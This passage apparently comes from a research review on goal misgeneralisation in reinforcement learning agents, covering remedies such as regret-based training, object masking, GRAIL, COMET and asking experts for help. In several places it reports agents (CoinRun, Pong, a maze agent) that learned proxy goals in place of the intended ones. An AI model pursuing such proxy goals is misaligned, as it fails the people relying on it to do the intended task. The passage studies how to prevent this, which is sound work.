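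The agent's observations also mattered a lot in the dish game. The researchers had included the dish's position six times in the agent's input to make the dish easier to detect. When they included the position only once, even domain randomisation was fairly reliable with very few separating levels. This fits the finding that networks favour features that are easy to extract.

Regret-based training took about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese games, and 110 instead of 60 with keys and chests, because the adversary needed extra episodes to assess levels. The agents still scored well in ordinary levels. Using the extra time for more domain randomisation was less effective. In the dish game, it eventually worked when 0.1% of levels distinguished the goals. When fewer did, domain randomisation achieved less in 1.5 billion training steps than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

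In imitation learning, researchers can choose among demonstrations instead of having an adversary choose levels. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a method called Cupid traced the bookshelf robot's failures to particular demonstrations, so the researchers knew what to rebalance. Such a method doesn't require anyone to guess the spurious cue in advance, but it can only be used after the robot has failed.

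### Changing the training objective

Designers who know the spurious concept can add a reward or penalty that separates it from the intended one, like the penalty that stopped a language model from making pointless web searches. Many training algorithms already include a more general remedy. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies policy confounding, in which an agent's own habits create a spurious correlation. For example, an agent that always walks the same route could learn to turn after a certain number of steps instead of looking for the corner.

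Suau found that this problem is less severe when training uses the advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the agent would do in that state. Suppose the agent takes its habitual action 90% of the time, and this action is worth 1 while the alternative is worth 0. The average is 0.9, so the habitual action has an advantage of only 0.1. Training therefore reinforces the habit much less than it would if it used the action's full value of 1. In Suau's experiments, agents trained in this way did better when they left their usual routes.

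Using the advantage requires no knowledge of the spurious concept and makes training steadier. But it can't be enough by itself, because Proximal Policy Optimization uses the advantage and still produced the misaligned CoinRun and Pong agents. In CoinRun, the correlation came from the way the levels were built, not from the agent's behaviour.

### Limiting what the agent observes

The most direct way to stop an agent from using a spurious feature is to withhold it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent called CausalPPO, which receives only 4 relevant features of its environment, while a standard agent also receives 8 spurious ones. CausalPPO can't learn to use the spurious features, but its designer has to know which features to withhold.

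Like pruning the opponent in Pong, this can remove useful information. Gerigk and colleagues mention a more selective method, AC-VLA, which removes the images from a robot's wrist camera only while its gripper is closed.

Object masking removes the background instead of a particular cue. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, blanked out everything on an Atari screen except the objects, then trained agents on the result. They tried four kinds of mask:

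- Object masks keep each object's appearance.
- Binary masks replace every object with a white box.
- Class masks give the boxes a different shade for each type of object.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate image.

They compared these with ordinary pixels and a plain list of the objects' properties. The table shows Pong scores, where 21 is the maximum. All the agents had trained on ordinary Pong.

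| Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.38 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |
| List of properties | 21 | −21 | −20.88 |

The masks left the opponent visible during training, so the agents could have relied on it, but those with object masks apparently didn't. The researchers suggest that masking works together with the convolutional network's preference for nearby relationships. The ball touches the agent's paddle when it bounces, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. A list of properties has no spatial layout, which might explain why agents given one failed completely.

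This explanation is incomplete, because the pixel agents also used convolutional networks and Pong has little background to remove. The results for three of the masks varied widely. With binary masks, for example, the interval for the score against the lazy opponent ran from −2 to 20. The researchers trained three agents for each kind of input, so training another three might have given a different ranking.

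Masking usually did not lower scores in the original games, and in Ms. Pac-Man, object masks raised the score from 3,174 to 5,880. In Riverraid, where the player flies along a river, the masks hid the river. Agents with object masks still scored 7,939, about the same as the pixel agents' 7,849, apparently because they had learned the river's layout by playing. Hiding the river had made them depend on that layout, so these agents scored only 2,904 when the researchers changed it, compared with 6,689 for the pixel agents.

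Users of object masking don't have to know the spurious concept, but they need a reliable way to find the objects, which was again OCAtari here. As in the tests on simplified games, masking gave little protection when objects behaved differently.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a way to change a robot policy's internal representation without removing any input. The method trains the representation to reflect how the task will proceed rather than how the scene looks. Changes to the camera, lighting, background and sensor noise reduced the policy's success less than they did for comparable policies. Editing a trained network's activations is less promising so far, because the edits to the maze agent suppressed its pursuit of the cheese more easily than its attraction to the corner.

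### Refining concepts that a language model proposes

Designers can give an agent a rough version of the right concepts instead of hiding the wrong information. This is difficult because a concept's useful meaning depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being "left of a ladder" helps only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder. In Skiing, the player has to steer before reaching a flag, so "left of the flag" has to apply further up the slope.

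Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIL*, let the agent learn these meanings. Their agent follows rules such as "go right if you are left of a ladder on the same level". A small network decides how far each relation holds, from 0 to 1, based on the relative positions of the two objects. Training proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes a short program for each relation, giving its general meaning.
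2. The agent learns by reinforcement learning in a simplified game with no enemies, where only major achievements earn reward. It also incurs a penalty when its version of a relation differs from the language model's.
3. The researchers fix the learned relations, bring back the enemies, and train a second, ordinary neural policy alongside the rules.

The quantity that training minimises in the simplified game is

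$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \left(1 - k\,\frac{t}{T}\right) c\,L_{\text{align}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss and $L_{\text{align}}$ measures the disagreement with the language model over a grid of 49 by 49 relative positions. The number $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $t/T$ is the fraction of training completed. If $k = 1$, the penalty fades to zero by the end.

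In the simplified Kangaroo, agents that used the language model's programs unchanged scored 910 with Claude and 1,112 with GPT-4o. Agents that learned the relations with no guidance scored 1,280. GRAIL with Claude scored 3,625, close to the 3,683 scored by an agent that used relations written by an expert. The guidance mattered less in Seaquest, where agents scored 953 without it and 981 with it.

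The results were more mixed in the full games. In this table, a goal means reaching the joey in Kangaroo or rescuing all six divers in Seaquest.

| Agent | Kangaroo score | Kangaroo goals per episode | Seaquest score | Seaquest goals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network only | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0 |
| Expert's relations | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
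| GRAIL with Claude | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

GRAIL with Claude had the highest score in Kangaroo but reached the joey much less often than the agent with the expert's relations. In Seaquest, only the GRAIL agents rescued all the divers, but they scored far lower than the other agents. Shindo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reward and completing the goal. Much of the trade-off probably comes from the games' scoring, which rewards fighting enemies, so better concepts alone wouldn't remove it.

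Some of the learned relations were spurious. One version of "left of a ladder" also responded to a ladder on a different platform, and one version of "on a ladder" favoured the top platform regardless of the ladder, probably because reaching the top earned so much reward. These errors typically appeared when the penalty for disagreeing with the language model was too weak. But performance also improved as the relations moved away from the language model's versions, so a penalty that stayed strong could limit the agent's performance. Reducing the penalty over time made training faster and less sensitive to the penalty's initial strength.

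GRAIL does not require anyone to name the spurious concept, but its designers supply much of the solution. They fix the list of relations and the rules in advance, and the rules already include heading for ladders in Kangaroo. The method also needs a simplified version of the game and a separate training stage.

### Learning which object causes which

A causal world model describes how each part of an environment affects the others. In Pong, it should show that the opponent moves because of the ball, while the ball keeps moving by itself until it hits something. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* introduces a method called COMET that tries to extract such a model:

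1. A person plays the game for about 8,000 steps while COMET records the screen and the console's memory.
2. An object extractor, again from OCAtari, lists the objects and their positions.
3. COMET searches for simple equations that link each position to a memory cell. It might find, for example, that the ball's height is cell $s_i$ minus 14.
4. It then searches for equations that describe how each cell changes, such as $s_i \leftarrow s_i + s_j$. This brings in a new cell, $s_j$, and the search continues until every relevant cell has an equation.
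5. GPT-4o labels the cells. Here it would identify $s_j$ as the ball's vertical speed.

COMET found the correct memory cells for the objects in Pong and Freeway. The researchers checked some of its other findings by changing the memory directly. For instance, when they set the ball's horizontal speed to zero, it moved straight up and down.

But COMET wrongly concluded that the opponent's speed was the same as the ball's speed, because the two nearly always matched. The opponent actually compares its height with the ball's and moves towards the ball, but this rule is more complicated, and the search favours simple equations. COMET had learned a spurious relation from the same correlation that misled the Pong agents. The researchers proposed correcting this by having COMET change the ball's speed and observe the effect on the opponent, but had not yet built this in.

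The researchers also didn't train an agent with the model, so they haven't shown that it prevents the Pong error. Even a perfect model might not, because an agent trained inside it could still learn to follow the opponent. The model would be more useful for creating altered games, such as one where the opponent stands still. These games could run quickly, since the researchers' reimplementation of Pong ran 30 to 100 times faster on a graphics card than the original. Nobody needs to know the spurious concept to use COMET, but it needs access to the game's memory, which has no equivalent in the physical world.

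### Asking for help

If designers can't prevent every error, an agent could hand control to an expert in unfamiliar situations. Trinh and colleagues tried this with a CoinRun agent, and the expert was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. They tested five measures of the first agent's uncertainty for deciding when to hand over control, such as whether the probability of its most likely action was below a threshold. All five increased the number of coins collected, even when the agent rarely handed over control.

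However, asking for help at random times worked significantly better than using any of these measures. An agent that asks at random gets some help early in the level, when the expert can still guide it to the coin, while an agent that asked when it was uncertain mostly did so after it had run past the coin. Trinh and colleagues also tested a program that detects unusual observations. Using it to decide when to ask worked about as well as asking at random when the program received the output of the agent's next-to-last layer, and worse when it received the screen image, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels.

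Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask an expert for help in 19 environments. They penalised each step under the expert's control, so an agent couldn't do well by always asking. No method was the best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 of the 19, a controller trained with access to the expert and the test environment did substantially better, so the methods have considerable room for improvement. Most of the tests made the tasks harder or changed them in other ways, and weren't designed to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

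Before it has met the expert, an agent also has to decide how often to ask for help. Danesh and colleagues simulated the interaction on the training tasks, with the agent as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy as the learner, and chose the settings that worked best for this pair. Methods that chose their settings this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that asking for help can work even when some mistakes are permanent. With its algorithm, both total regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of time steps, so the agent eventually needs help in only a tiny fraction of steps. The agent must be able to apply what it learns in one state to similar states. This could be a problem for an agent like the one in CoinRun, because if its network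 doesn't detect the coin, it may not distinguish a level with a moved coin from a familiar one.

Asking an expert for help requires no knowledge of the spurious concept and leaves performance in training unchanged, but it takes up the expert's time later, and an expert may not be available. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) raises this objection and replaces the expert with a group of policies that learn from their own combined decision. The groups recovered from faulty sensors in simulated control tasks, but only if each policy had some of its observations hidden at random. The method seems poorly suited to correcting a wrong goal. If every policy had learned to run to the end of the level, their combined decision would be to keep running.
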